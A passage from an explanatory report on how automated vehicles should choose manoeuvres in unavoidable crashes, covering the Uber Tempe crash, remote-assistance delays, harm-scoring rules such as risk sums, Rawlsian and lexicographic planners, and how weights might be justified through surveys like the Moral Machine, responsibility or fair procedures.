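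Uber had also kept Volvo's warning and braking systems switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving and changed its own software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could not prevent a crash.

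A real event in the same report resembles the oncoming-car case. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In one of them, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The situation does occur, then, and a person can sometimes resolve it. But this operator's job was to watch the road, and steering away meant hitting a parked car rather than a pedestrian.

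### Autopilot and control handed back too late

In 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reportedly found that in crashes it was investigating, Tesla's Autopilot had stopped controlling the car shortly before impact. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the ten-second rule in Regulation 157 does not apply to it. The United Nations has a separate regulation for Level 2 systems.

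Drivers gain almost nothing when the system gives up control in the last second before a crash. An attentive driver could already have braked, and a distracted driver could not react in time. These crashes involved hardly any wait for the driver, so the harm more likely came from the seconds before the handover, when neither the system nor the driver slowed the car enough.

A late release could still make matters worse if it interrupted braking or steering that the system had already begun. Under Regulation 157, a lane keeping system that has started an emergency manoeuvre may end it only if the danger disappears or the driver switches the system off. Emergency braking must also stay available after the driver takes over.

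The release also affects who is blamed. A record of whether the automation was on at impact would show the human driving, even if she had been in control for only half a second. This is an example of the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Investigators need to know what the system was doing in the ten seconds or so before the crash, and whether the driver had a real chance to respond.

### San Francisco and the queue for remote help

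Driverless taxis have no one inside to ask, so they wait for remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars reportedly stalled in the street while waiting for staff to confirm what to do. Waiting is usually safe for a stationary car, but not if it is blocking a junction.

An example with invented figures shows how such delays can grow. Suppose 40 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 80 a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and most cars get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises this to 120 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach anyone.

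Cars that share remote staff compete for attention when many need help at once, so responses can slow in a way they would not if each car had its own driver. A test with a few cars on an ordinary day would therefore be a poor guide to response times in a power cut, a flood or an earthquake.

In San Francisco, the wait itself caused the harm, which was blocked traffic rather than a collision. This harm grows the longer a car waits, particularly if an ambulance or a fire engine needs to get through. A car could reduce it by moving out of the junction before asking for help. If no answer came within a set time, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over at the nearest safe place. This deadline would be like the one derived in the previous section, but tens of seconds long rather than two or three.

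### How fast remote operators respond

In 2026, US Senator Ed Markey opened an inquiry into how quickly the remote operators of automated vehicles respond. It concerns companies' general practice rather than a single crash, so it cannot by itself show that a wait hurt someone. To be useful, it needs more than average response times, because a fleet that answers 99 per cent of requests within 5 seconds could still leave the remaining cars stranded for several minutes.

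A response takes time because the request has to reach a free member of staff, who must then look at the camera images, understand the situation and send an answer. If the data link adds a quarter of a second in each direction, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the combined delay. That would matter to someone steering the car remotely, but it is a small addition to the several seconds that someone answering a question needs to understand the scene.

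A remote operator therefore could not help in the oncoming-car case, because the answer would arrive after the crash even with no queue and a perfect connection. Remote operators can help with slower problems, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. Most companies probably need them for problems of this kind.

Regulators are still working out the terms. A British paper for the October 2026 meeting on the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates remote assistance, in which the automated system continues to drive, from remote driving, in which a person outside the car drives. The distinction matters for waiting times because if the connection fails during remote assistance, the automated system can still decide what to do, but during remote driving the car may have nobody in control.

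The paper suggests that future rules could cover what a car does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. In the United States, NHTSA plans voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance, but it is taking comments until at least July 2027.

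## How options can be scored

If no driver or remote operator can answer in time, the car has to compare the manoeuvres itself. It has to predict who each one would hurt and how badly, then combine those harms into a score using a rule its designers have chosen. In the oncoming-car case, three defensible rules lead to three different manoeuvres from the same predictions.

### From a list of manoeuvres to a choice

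The car lists the manoeuvres it can still perform and predicts whom each might hit. For each person, it estimates the probability of a collision and the severity of the injury. It then applies the weights, combines the results into one score per manoeuvre and carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a complete planner of this kind. The planner generates a set of trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point, and repeats the whole calculation at each time step.

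The car can only choose a manoeuvre that is on its list. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a planner that normally penalises areas prohibited by traffic rules so heavily that its search avoids them. If a separate check finds that the planned path conflicts with human reasons, the planner can temporarily lower this penalty and search again. A car could then cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. An emergency may leave no time for a second search, so the first list should include manoeuvres that break traffic rules.

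Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to estimate each road user's most likely path and the spread of possible positions around it. The more the car's planned path overlaps with that spread, the more likely a collision is. A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, which is scored from 0 to 1. If the car has a 50 per cent chance of hitting someone and the harm would be 0.6, that person's risk is 0.30. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* criticises ethicists for discussing only severity, as if the collision were certain, and engineers for concentrating on probability.

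A manoeuvre can also have several possible outcomes. Goodall imagines an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus steers back, nobody is hurt, but it probably won't, and the two vehicles would then hit each other off-centre, which is more dangerous than a full head-on crash. For a manoeuvre X with possible outcomes x, Goodall's simple score is

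f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x|X),

where s(x) is the severity of an outcome and P(x|X) is its probability if the car chooses X. Suppose the severe crash counts as 8 and the moderate one as 5. If the bus has a 10 per cent chance of steering back, squeezing past scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the car should take the head-on crash. Squeezing past becomes better only if that chance is above 37.5 per cent. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because they put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

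### Injury risk and impact speed

The severity of an injury depends largely on how suddenly a person's speed changes in the crash. For a collision between road users A and B, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate A's change in speed as

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If two cars of equal mass crash head-on at 50 km/h each, both change speed by 50 km/h. If one of them has already stopped, as the automated car has in the oncoming-car case when it brakes fully, both change speed by only 25 km/h. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2.

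An injury-risk curve converts speed into a probability of injury or death. Such curves are usually logistic, which means that they rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off. For a pedestrian hit by the front of a car at v km/h, the road-safety researchers Rosén and Sander estimated the probability of death as

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090·v)).

The curve gives 1.5 per cent at 30 km/h, 3.6 per cent at 40 km/h and 8.3 per cent at 50 km/h. In the Tempe crash, the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, where the curve gives 23 per cent. If the car had braked hard at the start of the one-second hold, the impact speed would have been an estimated 27 km/h, where the curve gives 1.1 per cent.

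Sources give very different estimates of a pedestrian's risk of death at the same speed. Davnall mentions a well-known claim that a pedestrian hit at 40 mph (64 km/h) has an 80 per cent chance of dying, and calls it a simplification of many statistics. Rosén and Sander's curve gives 24 per cent at that speed. A car using one figure could choose differently from a car using the other in the same emergency, even if both weighed everyone's harm identically.

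The direction of the impact also matters for people inside a car. Davnall quotes research by Richards in which a driver whose speed changed by 30 mph had a 3 per cent risk of death in a frontal impact and a 25 per cent risk when the other vehicle hit the driver's side. For a change of 40 mph, the risks were 17 and 85 per cent. A swerve that turns the car sideways before it hits something could therefore be far more dangerous for its occupant than a frontal crash at the same speed.

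Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate logistic curves to American crash data for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Their harm value is the probability of at least a serious injury (level 3 on a medical scale of injury severity). They did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They deliberately left age and sex out of the model, which avoids discrimination but makes the predictions less accurate, because an 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 20-year-old hit at the same speed.

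*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) proposes that the car itself calculate injury severity in real time. In its example, a car with two occupants must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. Two people are in danger either way, so a rule that minimises harm depends entirely on the severity estimates.

### Three rules and three manoeuvres

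The table gives invented risks of serious injury for the oncoming-car case and replaces the simpler two-person version used earlier. Anyone not mentioned in a row is assumed to be unhurt.

| Manoeuvre | Occupant of the automated car | Other person at risk | Sum | Worst individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | Oncoming driver, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Swerve into the opposite lane | 0.20 | Uninvolved driver, 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
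| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.02 | Pedestrian, 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule is to minimise the sum, which is the expected number of serious injuries. Under this rule, the car swerves onto the pavement. That is the worst manoeuvre for the pedestrian, but it is so much safer for the car's occupant that it gives the lowest sum, even though both people count equally.

Weighting the risks can change this result. Suppose the car multiplies the risk to uninvolved people, here the pedestrian and the driver in the opposite lane, by a weight w. If w is below 1.2, the car still chooses the pavement. Between 1.2 and 1.6 it chooses the opposite lane, and above 1.6 it brakes. A modest disagreement about w can therefore lead to any of the three manoeuvres.

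The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed minimising the risk to whoever is worst off. He calls this a Rawlsian algorithm, after the philosopher John Rawls. Leben compares each person's chance of survival, but the rule works the same way with the risks in the table. The highest individual risk is 0.30 if the car brakes, 0.25 if it enters the opposite lane and 0.40 if it mounts the pavement, so the car enters the opposite lane. If two manoeuvres tie, the car compares the next-highest risks.

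This rule prevents the car from concentrating danger on one person to lower the total, but it ignores how many people are in danger. If one manoeuvre gave a single person a 0.26 risk of serious injury and another gave ten people a 0.25 risk each, the car would choose the second, which would cause 2.5 serious injuries on average instead of 0.26.

Another approach is to forbid the car to shift risk to uninvolved people. This excludes both swerves, so the car brakes and hits the vehicle that caused the emergency. The ban doesn't depend on precise estimates, because the car only has to identify who is uninvolved. But the car would still brake if braking were almost certain to kill both drivers and swerving carried a 1 per cent risk of a broken leg.

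A literal ban would also exclude almost every swerve, because nearly all swerves create some small risk for somebody. The designer therefore needs a risk threshold. The car also needs a fallback in case braking endangers an uninvolved person too, such as a motorcyclist close behind. Geisslinger and colleagues sort trajectories into four levels of validity. The planner picks from the highest level that contains any trajectory, and exceeds its maximum acceptable risk only when it has no better option.

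### Strict priorities

A designer can also rank road users and protect them in that order. In 2020, Wang, Huang and others published a controller that works this way. It first minimises the collision risk to the road users at the top of the list, then minimises the risk to the next group without increasing the risk to the first, and so on. This is called lexicographic optimisation because a dictionary sorts words in the same way, comparing the second letters only if the first are the same. The controller is also predictive, meaning it plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again.

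Suppose the ranking puts pedestrians first, people in other vehicles second and the car's own occupant last. In the oncoming-car case, the first comparison eliminates the pavement, because the other two manoeuvres do not endanger the pedestrian. The second comparison selects the opposite lane, where the other driver's risk is 0.25 instead of 0.30, so the car never compares the risks to its occupant.

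A strict ranking of groups is easy to explain, but it allows no trade-offs between them. If pedestrians rank above occupants, the car would accept near-certain death for its occupant to spare a pedestrian a 0.1 per cent risk, even though its estimates are not nearly that precise. A designer can reduce this problem by treating small differences in risk as ties.

A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart. Suppose the car ignores differences in pedestrian risk of less than 0.01, and only one lower-ranked person is in danger. That person's risk can change by at most 1, so weighting the pedestrian's risk more than 100 times as heavily always puts the pedestrian first. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a similar idea to turn a complete ranking of rules into a single adjustable cost function, which a computer can minimise by following its slope downhill.

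More recent work also ranks rules instead of people. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner for rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as staying 2 metres from a cyclist for the next five seconds. When the car cannot obey every rule, the planner first minimises violations of the most important ones.

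Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse define eight ethical concerns for a car in an inevitable collision and rank them according to six ethical theories, each of which gives the car a different setting. A carmaker that adopted this system would have to decide the order of the concerns by choosing a theory before the car could select a manoeuvre.

### Ethical valence theory

Evans and colleagues treat every road user as having a claim on how the car behaves. In their ethical valence theory, a person's valence is the strength of that claim, and the car is meant to satisfy the claims as well as it can, taking account of how badly each person might be hurt. In a related paper, *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues introduce a way to quantify harm, and they simulate three policies for dilemmas.

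Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, turn valence into a multiplier and work through an example. A car can hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. The calculation has five steps:

1. The car calculates each person's risk for each manoeuvre.
2. Every manoeuvre gives someone a risk above 0.2, so the car enters a hazard mode in which it ignores comfort and progress.
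3. It excludes any manoeuvre that makes a severe injury too likely. Harm above 0.8 is acceptable only if the collision probability is at most 0.6. The pedestrian's figures are 0.9 and 0.8, so the pavement is out.
4. It multiplies each remaining risk by the person's valence, which is 1 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles.
5. It adds up the adjusted risks, adds up the differences between every pair of people, and averages the two totals.

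The oncoming vehicle scores 0.38, the vehicle in front 0.49 and the wall 0.58, so the car hits the oncoming vehicle. This option also has the lowest unweighted sum and the lowest worst risk, so the example shows how to do the calculation but does not test whether the valences or the exclusion change the choice.

They do matter in the oncoming-car case in this report's table. With the same valences and formula, the opposite lane scores 0.35, braking 0.45 and the pavement 0.81. The pavement goes from the best option under the simple sum to clearly the worst, even before the car applies any exclusion.

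Poszler and colleagues accept that their method protects pedestrians twice, because pedestrians bring much less danger to the road. The injury estimate already accounts for how easily a pedestrian gets hurt, and the valence then gives a pedestrian's injury twice the weight of the same injury to someone in a car.

### The combined cost function

Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in one score. When every available trajectory is too risky, their planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises

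J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

The first term, J_B, is the average risk across all N road users the car has detected, ΣR_i/N. The second, J_E, measures inequality as the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The third, J_M, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The last term, J_R, accounts for responsibility by reducing how much a person's risk counts in the average if that person created the danger. The w's are weights.

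The table applies the first three terms to the oncoming-car case. It assumes equal weights, γ = 1 and four road users: the occupant, the oncoming driver, the uninvolved driver and the pedestrian. It also assumes that each manoeuvre makes its collision certain, so risk equals harm.

| Term | Brake in lane | Opposite lane | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Inequality | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.203 |
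| Greatest harm | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| **Total** | **0.650** | **0.521** | **0.708** |

The car chooses the opposite lane mainly because of the third term, greatest harm, which varies by 0.15 between the manoeuvres. Each of the other terms varies by only about 0.045. Equal weights therefore do not give the principles equal influence, and with these figures the planner behaves much like Leben's rule.

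Responsibility cannot change the result. The planner treats a road user as responsible if the collision would happen outside the area they could legally have reached, such as when a driver crosses the centre line. The discount for responsibility affects only the average, not the other two terms. Even if it removed the oncoming driver's whole contribution to the average, braking would still score 0.575, and the car would swerve towards a driver who had done nothing wrong.

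The inequality term can also favour a manoeuvre that harms someone and helps nobody. Suppose the car has detected only its occupant and the pedestrian. With equal weights, risks of 0.02 and 0.40 give a total of 0.99. If the occupant's risk rises to 0.40 as well, the total falls to 0.80, because the two risks are now equal. A designer could prevent this by giving inequality a lower weight, or by rejecting any manoeuvre that makes someone worse off without helping anyone.

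Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the automated car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed the car's occupants to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less. The planners differed less in the harm caused by simulated crashes, and the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

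The results suggest that a car can protect others with little added risk to its occupants, at least by the planner's own estimates. But most of the scenarios involved risks close to zero, so they provide little evidence about no-win scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues also did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

### Risk from other people's point of view

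Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. An automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may correctly calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver cannot predict what it will do.

Their planner calculates an egoistic cost for the car, an altruistic cost for other road users, and a collective cost that averages the two. They simulated 683 merging, turning and motorway scenarios seven times each, varying the costs and the level of uncertainty about the car's movements.

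Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic cost performed worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently reducing the risk to others by much more than the collective cost did.

These percentages are estimates of risk, not injuries, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict what an automated car will do are still at an early stage.

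The collective cost is less protective in the oncoming-car case than its name suggests. If everyone agrees about the risks, it is half the simple sum, so the pavement has the lowest score, 0.21. The pavement also has the lowest egoistic cost, because the occupant's risk there is only 0.02. The opposite lane has the lowest altruistic cost. In a real emergency, the pedestrian could not predict that the car was about to mount the pavement. This would increase the pavement's collective cost and might change the choice.

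### Errors and close calls

A small error in one risk estimate can change which option has the lowest sum. In the oncoming-car case, the pavement scores 0.42 and the opposite lane 0.45. If the car estimates the pedestrian's risk at 0.44 instead of 0.40, the pavement scores 0.46 and the car chooses the opposite lane.

Suppose each of the four risks in this comparison has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the two sums then has a standard deviation of 0.10, so there is a 38 per cent chance that the opposite lane is really the better option. To be 95 per cent sure of choosing correctly, the car would need to estimate each risk with a standard deviation of less than 0.01. That is unrealistic when the injury depends on how a stranger falls.

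A mistake in such a close case hardly changes the expected number of injuries, but it matters a great deal to the pedestrian, who faces a 40 per cent risk of serious injury under one option and none under the other.

A cautious designer could have the car brake unless another manoeuvre scored better by a clear margin. With the same errors, 95 per cent confidence requires a margin of about 0.16. The opposite lane scores 0.15 better than braking, which is slightly too little, but the pavement scores 0.18 better, so the car would still drive at the pedestrian. The margin protects only against poor estimates, so a designer who thinks the pedestrian deserves more protection has to add a weight or a ban.

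Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. Poszler and colleagues note that object-detection systems may be worse at recognising people with darker skin, and that laser sensors detect lorries more easily than pedestrians. A person the car fails to detect adds nothing to the score, so the car may steer towards that person. If a second pedestrian with the same risk were hidden behind the first, the pavement's true sum would be 0.82, the worst of the three options.

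If the car repeats the calculation when two options have similar scores, the pavement may score better at one moment and the opposite lane a tenth of a second later. A car that followed every change could start one swerve, reverse it and complete neither. Once it has begun to swerve, it should therefore change course only if the new manoeuvre is much better and still possible.

### Computing time

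Poszler and colleagues cite work on Geisslinger's planner in which ethical scoring takes about 2 milliseconds per trajectory. Scoring 50 trajectories one after another would take a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Scoring 500 would take a full second. In the oncoming-car case, that is half the time before impact even if the car brakes, and it would leave too little time to move a full lane sideways.

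The car can brake while it calculates, and a faster computer can score several trajectories at once. The designer can also have the car score fewer trajectories in an emergency, but a short list may leave out the best one. A computer still needs much less time than a driver. In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, drivers took 0.8 seconds on average just to look at the display.

### Braking in a straight line

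If Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, most of this calculation is unnecessary.

Her argument starts with the fact that braking and steering share the tyres' grip. A car that swerves can brake less hard, so it hits whatever is in its new path at a higher speed. If braking and steering together need more grip than the tyres have, the tyres start to slide and grip less well, and the car may spin. A spinning car may hit someone with its side instead of its bonnet, which is designed to reduce injuries to pedestrians, and its occupants lose the protection of the front crumple zone.

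A swerve is therefore justified only if the car can establish that hitting something else would be much less bad. Davnall doubts that it can. Its sensors scan a crowd from the side, so they may miss people at the back. They cannot detect whether someone is frail or whether a grass verge hides a ditch. People also react to the car. If schoolchildren run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, they may jump back into its path. Braking in a straight line is easiest for them to predict.

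Davnall limits this conclusion to cases with a single moving vehicle, where the car's own motion is the main source of danger. When another car is oncoming, stopping does not remove the danger from that car. She describes a head-on collision with a heavy truck as perhaps the hardest case of this kind.

Even with no other traffic, evasive steering does not always prevent a collision. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. Evasive steering avoided 81 per cent of the collisions and reduced the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone.

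This is good evidence that steering can help when the car has free space to steer into, but in a no-win scenario it has none. The average may also hide some violent crashes. If it counts avoided collisions as 0 km/h, the other 19 per cent happened at an average of about 47 km/h, which would support Davnall's warning that an unsuccessful swerve leads to a faster impact.

By her argument, a harm score also has to include the chance that the car loses control while swerving. The risks in the oncoming-car table are for swerves that go as planned. Braking would have the lowest sum only if the danger of losing control added more than 0.18 expected serious injuries to the score for swerving onto the pavement and more than 0.15 to the score for swerving into the opposite lane. A one-in-three chance of a spin that caused an average of 0.6 additional serious injuries would be enough. That is plausible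 on a wet road at high speed but less so on a dry road at 50 km/h.

In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), Bryant Walker Smith proposed giving weights to a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane, because a car cannot predict exactly what harm a manoeuvre will cause. He accepted that this compromise would sometimes fail, in return for getting the larger safety benefits of automation sooner. In the oncoming-car case, the car would probably brake in its lane, and it would not need to estimate how badly anyone would be hurt.

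## How the weights can be justified

Someone has to decide whether harm to a pedestrian counts the same as harm to the car's occupant or one and a half times as much. In the oncoming-car case, that decision can determine who gets hurt. The engineers who write the software have no special authority to make it, and the carmaker has a reason to favour the occupant, who is its customer. Whoever sets the weights could justify them by public preferences, a moral principle, the law or a fair procedure.

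### Leaving the weights out

A carmaker that would prefer not to set weights still has to decide how much each harm counts. A car that adds up the risks gives everyone a weight of one, and a car that protects only its occupant gives everyone else a weight of zero. A car that picks a manoeuvre at random treats one person on the left and five on the right as equally good reasons to steer away. Even Smith's short list of rules includes both avoiding humans and staying in the lane, so someone has to decide which matters more when they conflict.

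Always braking in the lane can kill more people than swerving, although it avoids choosing a victim. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, a legal article on regulating such dilemmas, von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) describes a car that can stay in its lane, where three pedestrians are on the road, or turn onto the pavement, where one pedestrian would have a 55 per cent risk of being killed. She leaves the risk to the three unspecified. If each of them has a 90 per cent risk of death even after the car brakes, staying in the lane kills 2.7 people on average and swerving kills 0.55.

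A carmaker can still defend braking with Davnall's argument that a car rarely knows enough to justify a swerve, and can add that the person on the pavement was safe until the car turned. But this defence includes the moral claim that it is better to accept about two additional deaths than to redirect the danger onto someone who was safe. The families of the three could fairly ask for the reasons, because an engineer who wrote "always brake" had months to think about it and lacks the excuse of a human driver who froze.

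### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors saw pictures of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving an automated car, such as a sudden brake failure, and clicked on the one they preferred. In each outcome, one group of one to five characters died and the other group survived. By the time of the analysis, more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

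Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The website also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because so many features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared.

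Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. Participants had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

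About 490,000 participants also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion had little effect on their preferences and reversed none of the nine. Preferences varied more by country. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. Spain is in the Western cluster, so a car that followed these preferences might need different weights in Spain and France.

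Some of the differences correlate with economic conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. These correlations suggest that participants took the survey seriously, but they make it harder to treat the answers as morally authoritative. If living with inequality leads people to value the poor less, a car that adopted their preferences would add to the inequality.

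### Why a popular preference is not a weight

The researchers do not claim that governments should follow the survey's results. They say policymakers need not favour children, but those who do not will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child in a dilemma. This is a sensible use of the survey, because it helps identify rules that will be hard to explain. But unpopularity does not show that a rule is wrong, and few people would accept that homeless pedestrians should face more danger because a majority preferred to save executives.

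The figures also do not convert directly into weights. A gap of 49 points between the young and the old could arise if every participant spared the young about three times out of four, or if 49 per cent always spared the young and the other 51 per cent ignored age. A carmaker that gave children extra weight on the grounds that the public wanted it might therefore be going against the views of most people.

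Either way, the survey measured how often people preferred one group, not how much more they thought its members' lives should count. If everyone valued a child's life 1 per cent more than an adult's, everyone would spare the child when all else was equal. To estimate a weight, researchers would have to vary the risks. For example, they could ask whether a car should expose a pedestrian to a 40 per cent risk of serious injury to spare its occupant a 50 per cent risk, then repeat the question with 60, 70 and 80 per cent for the occupant. If half the respondents changed their answer at 60 per cent, the typical weight for the pedestrian would be 1.5.

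Participants in the Moral Machine knew exactly who the characters were and that they would certainly die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car might recognise a small pedestrian as a child, but it cannot identify an executive. Participants' clearest preferences were about features that a car cannot detect reliably or perhaps should not use, such as age. Their preferences were too weak to be much use in policy on the choices in the oncoming-car case, which are whether to favour pedestrians over occupants and whether to stay in the lane.

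The participants also chose to take part, and the sample probably resembles the internet-connected public more than the whole population. Even with a better sample, a majority's preference would not be enough to justify the weights. If most people in a country own cars and prefer to protect occupants, that preference alone does not entitle them to put more danger on the minority who walk.

### Language models as moral scorers

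A developer could ask a language model instead of the public. The car's software would describe the scene in words, and the model would rate each manoeuvre. This is attractive because a model can respond to combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to include in a formula.

However, a model learns from what people have written and from further training by the company that built it. Its ratings would therefore mix public opinion with the company's preferences, and nobody could easily separate the two, so the model would not be a new source of authority. Close agreement with the Moral Machine would not validate it either, since a model that agreed perfectly would also favour executives.

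A developer would have to check that the ratings depend on the right things. One test is to reverse the order in which two manoeuvres are listed and see whether the preferred one changes. Another is to replace "a teenager" with "a pedestrian" while keeping the risks the same. If either change alters the choice, the model is responding to the wording.

A model that took even one second to answer would be too slow for most emergencies, so it would be more useful before the car goes on sale. It could test a proposed rule on thousands of written cases and flag those where the result is objectionable. People could then decide whether to change the rule.

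### Equal weight and the motorcyclist with a helmet

Counting everyone equally seems the least controversial principle, but it can mean different things. In von Ungern-Sternberg's case, swerving would expose one person to a 55 per cent risk of death, and staying in lane would endanger three pedestrians. A car that minimises expected deaths should swerve if each pedestrian's risk exceeds 18.3 per cent, because the three risks then add up to more than 55 per cent. A car that protects whoever is worst off should swerve only if each pedestrian's risk exceeds 55 per cent. Both rules treat the four people as equals, the first by giving equal weight to each person's harm and the second by giving each person an equal claim not to bear the worst risk.

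Another difficulty is that a car can give every life the same weight and still make a choice that many people would find unfair. In Goodall's helmet case, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The helmet makes that rider more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will always hit the rider who took the precaution.

The obvious remedy is to leave helmets out of the calculation. In an invented example, the rider with a helmet has a 20 per cent risk of death if hit, and the other rider 30 per cent. A car that ignored helmets would score the two options equally. If it then hit each rider half the time, the average risk would be 25 per cent, so this fairer policy would cause one more death in every 20 such crashes than always hitting the rider with the helmet. Always hitting the rider without a helmet would cause two more, and would amount to punishing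 someone for carelessness.

The automated car should still take some differences in protection into account. A person in a car has a seat belt, airbags and a steel body, and most people would think it right to hit another car at low speed rather than a pedestrian, even though this also directs the crash at the better-protected person. One relevant difference is that a helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone, whereas a car protects its occupant but also brings most of the danger to the road. The designer therefore needs a reason for each feature the car uses, beyond the fact that it improves the injury prediction.

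### Responsibility for the danger

That reason appeals to responsibility, which the philosopher Antti Kauppinen has defended as a ground for weights. If someone has to bear a risk, it seems fairer for the person who created the danger to bear it. In the oncoming-car case, this favours braking and hitting the car that crossed the line rather than swerving into anyone else.

A small discount for responsibility would not have this effect. With the risks assumed in the previous section, counting the oncoming driver's risk at half its value would only make braking tie with swerving into the opposite lane, and swerving onto the pavement would still score best. Braking would score best only if his risk counted for less than about two-fifths of anyone else's, because braking also endangers the occupant, who did nothing wrong. A designer who mainly wants to protect the pedestrian should give the pedestrian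 more weight directly.

Responsibility is also hard to observe. The car can detect that a vehicle has crossed the line, but not whether its driver was looking at a phone, had a heart attack or was avoiding a child. Only the driver looking at a phone is clearly to blame. Even that driver hardly deserves a serious injury for a few seconds of inattention, and any passengers would also be at risk despite not being at fault.

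Illegal crossing raises the same problem. Someone who runs across a motorway at night takes an obvious risk. Someone who crosses a city street because the nearest crossing is half a kilometre away also breaks a rule, but the street's planners share the responsibility. The car would probably classify both people the same way. These problems are a reason to use responsibility cautiously, perhaps to choose between manoeuvres with similar scores, and not to treat someone's life as worth less.

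### A rule that everyone at risk could accept

Another approach, which Keeling has explored, is to ask whether everyone exposed to the risk could accept the rule. One advantage over a survey is that a majority cannot simply outvote the people who would be worse off. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) reasons this way and, like Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, considers each person's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. It argues that software that minimises the number of victims might be justifiable if it lowers every road user's risk equally.

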